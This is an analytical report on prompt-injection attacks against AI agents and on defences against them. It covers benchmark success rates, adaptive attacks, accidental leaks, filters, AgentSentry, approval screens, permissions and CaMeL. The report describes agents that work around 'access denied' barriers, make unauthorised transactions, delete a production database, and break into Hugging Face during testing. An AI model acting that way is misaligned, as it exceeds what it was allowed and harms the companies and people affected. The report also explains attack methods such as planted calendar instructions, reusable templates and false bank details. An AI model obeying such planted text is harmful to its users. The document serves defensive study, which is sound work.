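Anthropic reported its own safety tests of Claude Opus 5 in a *System Card* (2026), published on July 24. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

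OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra on a Gray Swan benchmark, with safeguards on. It reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's card reports 20.0%. The two companies used different sets of attacks. Anthropic's version had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, while OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two competitions in 2026. Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better than Astra, but the ratio of their rates (8.5% to 2.0%) is not a reliable measure of the difference.

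Both tests use collections of existing attacks, so nobody was adjusting the text to beat Opus 5 or Astra. The 15 attempts are draws from the collection, whereas a real attacker would change the wording after a failure. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The few attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A strong new model can therefore score well on old attacks partly because few of them were developed against a model that strong.

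OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In these tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so the test may mostly measure defence against attacks like those used in training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach at a company.

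Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The scenarios were also Anthropic's own, run in its own software.

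The table compares the main tests.

| Test | Model | Could attackers adjust to the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Yes, after reading each reply | 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt |
| *The Framing Gap* | GPT-4o | Partly; the researchers reworded their own attacks | 0% for overt attacks, 40% after rewording |
| *Silent Egress* | Qwen2.5 7B | No | 88% of runs |
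| Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's version | Claude Opus 5 | No | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's version | GPT-6 Astra | No | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

Companies may already be using newer models than the ones these figures describe. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 as released on November 9 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. On December 1, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan pays for the tracker itself and controls what it publishes, so the tracker is more independent than a system card, but the laboratories it ranks are also Gray Swan's customers.

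### Why a low rate may not reassure

An attacker can usually try more than once, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts and about 87% over 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Even at Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, the chance over 200 attempts is about 33%.

Published results for repeated attempts show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and 100 attempts with strong attacks from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent.

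| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Published rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The published rates are lower mainly because an average hides differences between situations. Suppose half of all agent set-ups can't be fooled and the other half obey 2% of the time, for an average of 1%. After 200 attempts, the attacker has succeeded against about 98% of the weak set-ups and none of the strong ones. The overall rate is therefore 49%, compared with 87% if every set-up obeyed 1% of the time. The lower rate shouldn't reassure a company that doesn't know which half it is in.

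According to VentureBeat's figures, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks on the same model through a screen succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The coding result is therefore a poor guide for a company that wants the model to operate office software.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker, because someone who sees why an attack failed can write a better one. In the competition, the number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants didn't run out of ideas. A stranger who emails a company usually can't see the agent's reply, but can buy the same product and practise on it first. Their first email may then be much more likely to succeed than the average attack in a benchmark.

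Attackers can reuse a working attack against many targets. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One participant wrote all 63 versions. Reruns of successful attacks on the same robust model worked at least half the time, so an attacker with a text that has already worked may need only two or three tries. A template that works against one company will probably work against others that use the same model.

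Each failed attempt may alert someone to the attack. An administrator who notices the third suspicious email can block the sender and search for the rest. None of the benchmarks includes such a defender, so the calculation for 200 attempts assumes that nobody notices the attacker. That is plausible for text in a web form or a log, but less so for 200 emails to the same person.

### Planted text in the wild

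These tests measure how often attacks succeed once an agent has read them. A company's actual risk depends as much on how many attacks its agents read as on which model it chooses. If its agents read 50 serious attacks a year, a number chosen only for illustration, it should expect about two successful attacks a year at the 3.77% rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about one every ten years at Astra's 0.21%.

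Google and the security vendor Forcepoint both published evidence in 2026 that people outside research laboratories are planting instructions for AI agents. Finding an instruction on a web page doesn't show whether any agent read or obeyed it, or whether anyone lost anything. Some planted text isn't meant to do damage, like the hidden line in the job applicant's CV. Forcepoint sells data protection products, so it gains if the threat looks large, while Google sells agents and has some reason to make the threat look manageable.

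Attackers have also packaged malicious instructions for other people to install. Niu and colleagues cite reports of more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, the official marketplace for add-ons to the OpenClaw agent. This is the clearest sign of organised criminal tooling here, because a skill can carry both instructions and code and keeps working for everyone who installs it. However, the figure counts all published packages, including any that did no harm because nobody downloaded them. The same paper mentions more than 130 security flaws catalogued in OpenClaw in 2026, but that figure doesn't measure attacks.

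The February 2026 attack on Datadog's code repositories targeted a particular company's working agent, which goes further than planting text on a web page. No secrets leaked. There is no public report of attackers exploiting the Copilot and Salesforce flaws described earlier.

Confirmed harm to a company from planted text is much rarer in the public record than planted text itself. Such harm may really be less common, since many attempts are crude and current models refuse most of them. Poor detection probably also explains part of the gap, because many leaks in Lan and colleagues' tests came with a normal-looking answer.

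### Leaks and damage with no attacker

An agent can also send confidential data to the wrong place when nobody has tried to deceive it. It may misread a vague request, confuse two similar files or include too much background in a message. The employee who made the request may not find out until the recipient replies.

OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI doesn't mention any planted instructions in them. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent should stop and ask the user. ChatGPT users get this policy by default.

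| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
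| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some categories have higher rates than the overall figure, presumably because OpenAI calculates each category's rate only on the tasks that test it. The policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions but a smaller share of its data leaks, and it made no clear difference to Astra's data leaks. A payment is an obvious time to ask for confirmation, but an agent that attaches the wrong file may not realise it needs to ask.

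Astra does much better than Sol on both kinds of test, but the improvement is larger against planted text. Its failure rate on OpenAI's indirect attacks is about one-eighteenth of Sol's, while its rate of data leaks without the policy is less than a third of Sol's. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but a company that upgrades its model to deal with prompt injection may not see accidental leaks fall as much.

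Agents can also work around restrictions to finish a task. In another OpenAI test, agents met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol then looked for another way to do the same thing in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these cases had low stakes, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that would probably have stopped many of them. But access rules are meant to prevent such workarounds, and an agent with broad permissions has more ways around them than one with narrow permissions.

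Cyberhaven, which sells software that prevents data leaks, found a far higher rate. Agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of its 100 simulated publishing tasks. The 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 92%, but it assumes the tasks were a random sample of such work, which they were not, and a wider range of tasks could give a very different result. Publishing is also an especially risky job for an agent with access to confidential material, since anything it includes by mistake goes straight to readers. We can therefore infer little from the 87% rate about agents that update customer records or answer questions for staff.

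Leak rates also depend on what counts as a leak. A press release that names an unannounced product and an internal page that repeats a colleague's phone number might both count, though their consequences are very different. OpenAI got a rate of 4.5% and Cyberhaven got 87% for what sounds like the same failure, and much of that difference probably comes from the choice of tasks, models and definitions.

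Two other vendors rely on cases instead of tests. NordLayer, which sells network security to businesses, describes two leaks it observed. Two cases can show how a leak happens, but they can't support a rate or a comparison between products. Cyera, a data security company, has collected 188 cases. These can show which failures recur, but not how common they are, because nobody knows how many agent runs they came from. The rate would be 1.9% if they came from 10,000 runs, but 0.02% if they came from a million. Collections also overrepresent failures dramatic enough for someone to report.

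All three vendors sell products that companies might buy to prevent such leaks, so they benefit if accidental disclosure seems common. OpenAI benefits if it seems rare, yet it found that its best model at the time leaked data in more than 4% of difficult tasks. Since sources with opposing interests report the problem, it is hard to doubt that it exists, but none of the four sources shows how often it occurs in ordinary work.

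Agents have also caused damage outside simulations without an attacker's involvement. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a test with similar problems and a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of the hardest cases, and Astra never did. Few office agents get tasks like these, so the percentage doesn't predict how a service desk agent would behave. But the break-in shows that an agent can attack another company while pursuing a goal its own operator set, even when there is no hostile text for a filter to catch.

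## Training, filters and human approval

Several defences depend on a person, the model or other software recognising a harmful instruction or action. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in the text it retrieves, scan that text with separate software, check each tool call against the user's request, or have a person approve each call. All of these can miss attacks or block legitimate work. A filter that blocks every email would stop every attack sent by email, so a low attack success rate is informative only alongside a measure of how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

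### Training models to give retrieved text less authority

For this kind of training, the software first has to mark which text came from the user and which came from outside. Developers then plant instructions in the outside text and train the model to ignore them. In Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method, each training example pairs an answer that does the user's task with one that follows the planted instruction, and training makes the model more likely to give the first.

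A hijacked model often does both tasks in the same answer, and a method that judges whole answers can't separate the good part from the bad. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, therefore score each token. The model in training answers a request whose accompanying text contains a planted instruction. A frozen copy of the original model sees the same request without the planted instruction, and software calculates how likely that copy would have been to produce each token of the answer. The score is:

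log(probability from the frozen copy, clean text) − log(probability from the model in training, attacked text)

If the frozen copy gives a token a 1% chance and the model in training gives it 50%, the score is log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. Both models give similar probabilities to tokens that answer the user's question, so training changes those probabilities little.

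Peng and colleagues tested the method on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, against an automated attacker trained separately to beat each version. The attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 97.9% of examples against the original model, 94.0% after Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% after SecOPD. The model's average score on seven tests of ordinary ability stayed at 88.1%.

This is a big improvement, but the 9.0% comes from text tasks, in which a typical attack adds an unrelated sentence to an answer. For agents that use tools, Peng and colleagues tried only fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign. We therefore don't know how much SecOPD would help an agent working in a mailbox against an attacker who keeps adjusting the text. The method also assumes that the software can already identify untrusted text, which it often can't do when text has been copied.

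### Filters on inputs and outputs

A classifier is usually a smaller model that estimates whether text contains an attack. Developers train it on harmless text and known attacks. An input filter checks emails and web pages before the agent reads them. An output filter has to check the agent's tool calls as well as its answers, since an agent can leak data through a tool call and still give a harmless-looking answer.

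Filters are easy to add because they work with any model, but they remove a lot of legitimate material. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a published detector from the company Protect AI on 97 harmless tasks. It intervened in more than 60% of them, and the share that GPT-4o completed fell from 78% to 41%. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this detector and another called PIGuard reduced completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. Business email is full of instructions, so a filter that removes anything resembling one will often remove instructions the agent was supposed to follow.

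Vague requests make filtering harder. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much of the action the user left to outside text. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details. They succeeded 54.2% of the time when a document determined the action, for example when the user told the agent to work through an online to-do list. An attacker's item on that list can look like any other item. A service-desk agent that works through a ticket queue faces much the same problem.

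### Checking whether a tool call follows from the request

Runtime checks examine each action before the agent takes it. Task Shield, for example, compares each step with the user's goal. MELON reruns the agent with a different request and flags a tool call if the agent proposes it again, since the call then probably came from the retrieved text.

AgentSentry also reruns the agent, but it tries to repair the task instead of stopping it. It works as follows:

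1. Each time a tool returns content, AgentSentry saves a copy of the agent's context before the next action.
2. The model proposes its next action. In a separate run, a fixed audit question replaces the user's request. It asks whether the returned content is trying to direct the agent, which passages do so, and what action they call for. No proposed action takes effect during these runs.
3. Software deletes the passages identified by the audit and keeps the rest.
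4. AgentSentry repeats both runs with the cleaned content.
5. Software compares the proposed actions, which match only if they call the same tools with the same arguments. An alarm follows if the agent's next action disappears after the cleaning, even though the user's request is unchanged, and the action found by the audit disappears too.
6. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned content. It can make a tool call only if company policy permits the tool, and if the sensitive details come from the user's request, trusted records or the content that remains.

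The main score in step 5 is the probability of the proposed action with the original content minus its probability with the cleaned content. Zhang and colleagues ran each version once, so each probability is 0 or 1, and a score of 1 means the action depended on the deleted passages. Two other triggers are meant to detect slower attacks. One tracks the scores over three successive tool results, and the other checks whether the agent later proposes an action that an earlier audit found.

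In one test of AgentSentry, a user asked the agent to schedule a lunch, but a calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread email and forward it to an attacker. The agent first looked up a contact and then proposed creating the event. It still chose both actions when the planted instructions were removed, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent next proposed reading the unread email. It did not propose this when the instructions were removed, so AgentSentry blocked the action, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch.

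Zhang and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, with 949 attacks against each. The attack columns are averages over three types of attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentSentry | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with | Tasks completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2%, 0% | 78.4%, 76.3% | 50.4%, 74.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.9%, 0% | 72.2%, 75.3% | 40.2%, 71.7% |
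| Qwen3-Max | 33.2%, 0% | 85.6%, 80.4% | 57.7%, 82.5% |

The results on ordinary tasks changed by two to five tasks out of 97, so the apparent gain for GPT-3.5-turbo may be due to chance. AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Much of its benefit under attack comes from the repair step. In a test on office tasks with Qwen3-Max, ending the run at the first alarm also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 55% of tasks, compared with 92% when it continued from cleaned content.

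The extra runs make the agent slower and more expensive. With Qwen3-Max, they increased the average time for an ordinary task from 17 to 38 seconds and used two and a half times as many tokens.

Zero successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.39%, and this limit applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark. AgentSentry did worse on 96 longer tasks, where 11 attacks succeeded. In these tasks, the planted text took effect late, sat in the agent's memory or was spread over several documents. Zhang and colleagues also designed 36 attacks against their own method. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also got past AgentSentry.

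Both of those attacks planted a false fact, such as the wrong recipient, instead of an instruction. This is a serious gap for a company that pays invoices, because a supplier's letter can state a new account number. The agent has a good reason to use that number, and the letter contains no instruction to delete.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

AgentSentry's main results come from fixed attacks, and other defences with similar results have done badly once attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defence repeatedly, revising the text after each result. They used automated methods and a competition with more than 500 people. Attack success rates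 exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

AutoDojo followed in 2026 and used a much weaker attacker, which could see only how often an attack succeeded and had six rounds to improve it. The table shows both studies' results for defences against planted text. The AutoDojo figures are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell instructions from data | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
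| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Removes suspicious text from inputs | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
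| DRIFT | Restricts actions and checks for conflicts with the user's task | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

Nasr and colleagues beat PIGuard 71% of the time, compared with 28.0% in AutoDojo. Their automated attacker could see the filter's verdict and confidence score, and they deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. The studies also used different models. A stranger who emails a company is closer to AutoDojo's attacker, unless they have practised on the same product. Knowing how the defence worked also helped against MELON, raising the attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%.

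The choice of model can also make a defence look better than it is. On Claude Haiku 4.5, AutoDojo's fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter tested on that model against this attack would appear nearly perfect. A buyer should ask a vendor how often attacks succeed without the filter, and whether anyone has tried attacks designed to defeat it.

### How well people check

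A person can approve a harmful action without reading the request, or read it carefully and still lack the information needed to judge it. Anthropic's test of approval prompts suggests that many people miss even obvious problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, an action was approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often people approve requests without reading them, and that rate remains unknown for ordinary office software.

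*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the approval screen affects people's judgments. Eighty volunteers each used one of four kinds of screen to judge 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
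| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People who saw only a short description took a median of 16 seconds, so most were probably not clicking automatically. They approved more than half of the unsafe requests largely because the screen left out information they needed. The benefit of reorganising the log is less certain, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a real company, far fewer than half of requests would be unsafe, and people who rarely see a bad request would probably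 pay less attention.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks the user for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only those two details gives the user no reason to refuse. A useful prompt would also show the user's exact restriction and that the file came from raw invoice rows.

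The approval screen should also show the exact recipient, taken from the call that the software will run. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes tying approval to an action's real effect and having a trusted component display that effect, because a hijacked agent may describe its action misleadingly. If the recipient or the attachment changes after approval, the software should ask for approval again.

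The source of an instruction matters most when everything else looks normal. A reviewer would see a request to change a supplier's bank account quite differently if the approval screen showed that its only basis was an external email received that morning. Few agents record the source today, but a method like AgentSentry's could supply it, because it identifies the passage without which the agent would not have proposed the action.

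### Whether approval defeats the purpose of automation

Companies buy agents to save staff time, and reviewing the agents' actions reduces that saving. If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and each takes 33 seconds to review, as with the best screen above, one person spends nearly two hours a day approving them. Under that load, people start to approve everything. When an agent runs on a schedule, often nobody is available to approve its calls.

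The usual reply is that only a few kinds of action need approval. If ten of the 200 calls do, the daily approval time falls to about five and a half minutes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The system sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. The sorting has to be accurate, though, and very detailed rules are hard to maintain.

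Approval can also save time by catching mistakes early. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The experiment covered ordinary errors in long tasks and didn't test whether people noticed attacks.

Software could take over some of the checking. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and compares every action with the user's restrictions, so it works only if someone has written those restrictions down. When they let the monitor block actions by itself, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

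In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) doubt that software can replace human approval, because users often don't specify what they would consider acceptable, and text that deceives the agent may also deceive a second model that checks it. Of the 21 agent products Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval during a run and none relied on automated checks of the user's intent. The auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent seems close to an exception, so the finding of none may depend on the date or on how the study defined such checks.

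The reply is convincing for agents that work alongside a person and rarely take a dangerous action. It is less convincing for an agent whose whole job is taking such actions, like granting access requests. The company must then either have people review most of the agent's work or accept the risk.

### Are imperfect defences worth having?

Willison wrote that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", so he would rather remove part of the lethal trifecta than rely on recognising attacks. Many vendors take the opposing view that no single layer of defence has to be perfect as long as each makes an attack harder.

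Suppose a model obeys 5% of planted instructions, and a filter stops 90% of them before the model reads them. If the model and the filter fail independently, 0.5% of attempts succeed. The filter therefore raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs for one success from 20 to 200. But an attacker who sends 200 emails still has a chance of 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, that at least one succeeds.

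The adaptive tests mostly support Willison. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tried, including several in combination, which suggests that layers don't fail independently. AutoDojo's automated attacker needed only six rounds with a commercial model, so beating a filter may take little extra effort for anyone who can see whether an attack worked.

Other evidence favours partial defences. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and much of the text planted on the public web may be of that kind. SecOPD's drop from 94.0% to 9.0% came against an attacker trained to beat it, so better training can help against adaptive attacks too. Peng and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem and still recommend filters, monitoring and limits on what the agent can do.

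Neither side can show what an attack on a real company costs, or how many attackers give up when their first attempts fail. If a company must let an agent read outside text, a filter that stops most crude attacks is worth having as long as it doesn't block too much legitimate work. Willison's objection applies when the company treats a low attack rate as a reason to give the agent more authority. An agent that obeys one planted instruction in a thousand is tolerable if the worst it can do is mislabel a ticket, but not if it can change the company's DNS settings.

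## Permissions, network limits and separating reading from acting

The worst an agent can do depends on its credentials, its network connections and how its developers built it. A company can limit all three with ordinary software, so the limits don't depend on the model recognising an attack. They also block some legitimate work, and an attacker can still misuse whatever the agent is still allowed to do.

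### Permissions for one task

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its work requires. An agent's work changes with each request, so a permanent role is nearly always too broad. A stricter design allows a tool call only if the user is authorized to take that action, the company allows this agent to take it, and the current task requires it.

Suppose a finance employee has permission to open 40,000 documents, and the company limits its invoice agent to the 3,000 of them in the supplier folders. The employee asks the agent about one supplier, whose folder holds 12 documents. If the agent relied only on the employee's delegated identity, it could open all 40,000. The company's cap reduces that to 3,000, and a limit for the task reduces it to 12. ServiceNow's role masking is an example of the company's cap. The task limit is harder to set because something has to decide which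 documents the task needs, and the model shouldn't do that after reading outside text. Software can often take the limit from the record or ticket the user has open.

Permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of 21 agent products let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open. Each click on "always allow" widens those boundaries, and nothing narrows them. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. Permissions that expire when the task ends would avoid this growth.

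Credentials should expire quickly too. A token that lasts 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. But quick expiry won't stop an attack as fast as the one in the AWS test described earlier.

Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment is safer, because an agent can't leak a key it never had. A separate program can hold the key and add it to approved calls, so that neither the model nor any code it runs can read it. When Goel removed secrets from his test agent's environment, unsafe behaviour fell from ten runs in ten to none. Removing tools the task didn't need cut unsafe runs from four in ten to none, although the agent completed six tasks instead of seven. A filter for injected instructions only reduced unsafe runs from nine to five. Zero in ten is consistent with a true rate of up to about 26%, so these tests prove little by themselves, but the reason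 for removing keys doesn't depend on the sample size.

Each agent also needs its own account. If an agent that reads public tickets shares an account with one that resets passwords, an attacker who plants an instruction in a ticket may be able to use both sets of permissions. Separate accounts prevent this, and they let an administrator disable one agent without stopping the others. But a company with 30 agents and six applications could then have 180 sets of permissions to review.

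### Checking access before the model reads

Search software ranks documents by how well they match a question, which has nothing to do with who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, propose that a search return a document only if it meets both conditions:

relevance(query, document) > threshold, and policy(user, document) = permit

Arceo and Narsing's system attaches ownership details to each document when it enters the search index, and every passage inherits them. When a request arrives, the server checks who the user is and whether they may search that collection. It then removes any passage the user is not allowed to read before passing the rest to the model. The filtering comes first because Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything it receives.

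A test of access checks used three invented departments that shared one system and had 100 documents each. In 300 attempts, a user from one department asked for another's documents. Without the checks, 98% to 100% of these attempts returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the checks were on. The checks also stopped all 90 attempts that used prompt injection, 62% to 80% of which had succeeded without them.

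Little can be inferred about commercial products from the high rates without checks, because a search with no access rules will return other people's documents. The delay from adding checks is more informative. They took about 19 milliseconds, including 14 to contact the authentication server, while the model took three to seven seconds to respond. Arceo and Narsing also recommend running the whole agent loop on the server, so that a modified program on the user's computer can't skip the checks. Doing so added about three seconds.

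Checking permissions only after a search can make the search useless. Some databases choose the best matches from everyone's documents and then discard those the user may not read. This method found all the relevant passages in a collection of 100, but only 0.2% of them in a collection of 50,000, because other departments' documents had filled the list of matches. Databases that apply the access rule during the search avoid this problem.

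Both authors work for Red Hat. They built the system in OGX, an open-source framework, which they tested with synthetic documents and a simplified login service. The system also relies on ownership details being correct and staying the same after a document enters the index. In a real company, people change teams and managers withdraw access, so the system has to update the index quickly or check permissions in the original file store.

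Retrieval checks would have kept the redundancy spreadsheet from the sales employee in the earlier personnel example, but they would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the victim had permission to read everything Copilot retrieved.

### Limits on outbound traffic

If the agent has to read confidential data, the company can still restrict where the data goes. A firewall around the agent's machine is not enough, because several other computers may send data out on the agent's behalf.

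| Route | Computer that sends the request | Where the limit has to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Web request by a tool or program | The agent's own environment | A proxy, which forwards requests only to listed destinations |
| DNS lookup | The agent's environment, then a chain of DNS servers | The first DNS server, before it passes the name on |
| Image in an answer | The user's browser or email program | The software that displays the answer |
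| Link preview | Usually the chat provider's server | The chat settings, or the tool that posts the message |
| Email | The mail provider's server | The mail tool's list of permitted recipients |

Every route needs a limit, because an attacker can use any one that is left open. The simplest solution for DNS is to give the agent's environment no lookup service. The agent sends the full web address to the proxy, which checks it against the list and only then looks up the name. The chat window can block images from outside the company's own file store, and administrators can turn off previews for messages that agents post.

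The list of approved destinations should name particular services and accounts wherever possible, because an approved domain can also host relays and rented storage. An agent's output filters can fail, as Agentforce's did. Customers can't control some routes, such as the background processing in ReLeak.

A support agent can't work from a fixed list of recipients, because new customers write every day. The company could instead let it reply only to the address that opened a ticket and read only that customer's record while handling the ticket. An attacker who planted instructions in their own ticket would then mostly receive their own data. But these limits would also prevent the agent from copying in a customer's new adviser or using another customer's case to solve the problem.

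### How CaMeL separates reading from acting

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, 2025) keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, and can only return values such as a name or a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results in variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.

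Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023. CaMeL added labels that record where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

A system with labels needs a rule for combining them. FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, uses sets of people, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, while Ben, Carla and Dev may read the meeting notes. Only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

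{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

For trust, FIDES combines the lists of possible authors instead, which puts the authorship test from earlier into a form that software can apply.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee tells a CaMeL agent to "send the contract to the address in the meeting notes". The notes are in a shared document that an outside consultant can edit.

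1. The privileged model sees the request and the list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a program that fetches the notes, extracts an email address from them, fetches the contract and sends it to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and labels them as text the consultant could have written.
3. The quarantined model finds an email address in the notes. The interpreter stores the address with the same label.
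4. The interpreter fetches the contract and labels it with the people who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, the policy checks where the address came from and whether its owner may read the contract.

If the consultant has hidden an instruction in the notes to forward the employee's mailbox, the quarantined model may be misled. But the attack fails however persuasive the text is, because that model has no tools and the program contains no step that reads the mailbox.

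The consultant could instead replace the address with their own. The program still receives a valid email address and runs as planned, so without a policy it sends the contract to the consultant. A policy that allows the contract to go only to authorised readers prevents this, but it may also block the correct address if that belongs to a new client's lawyer whom nobody has added to the list. When the policy blocks an address, the agent must give up or ask the employee, who has to check whether the address is wrong.

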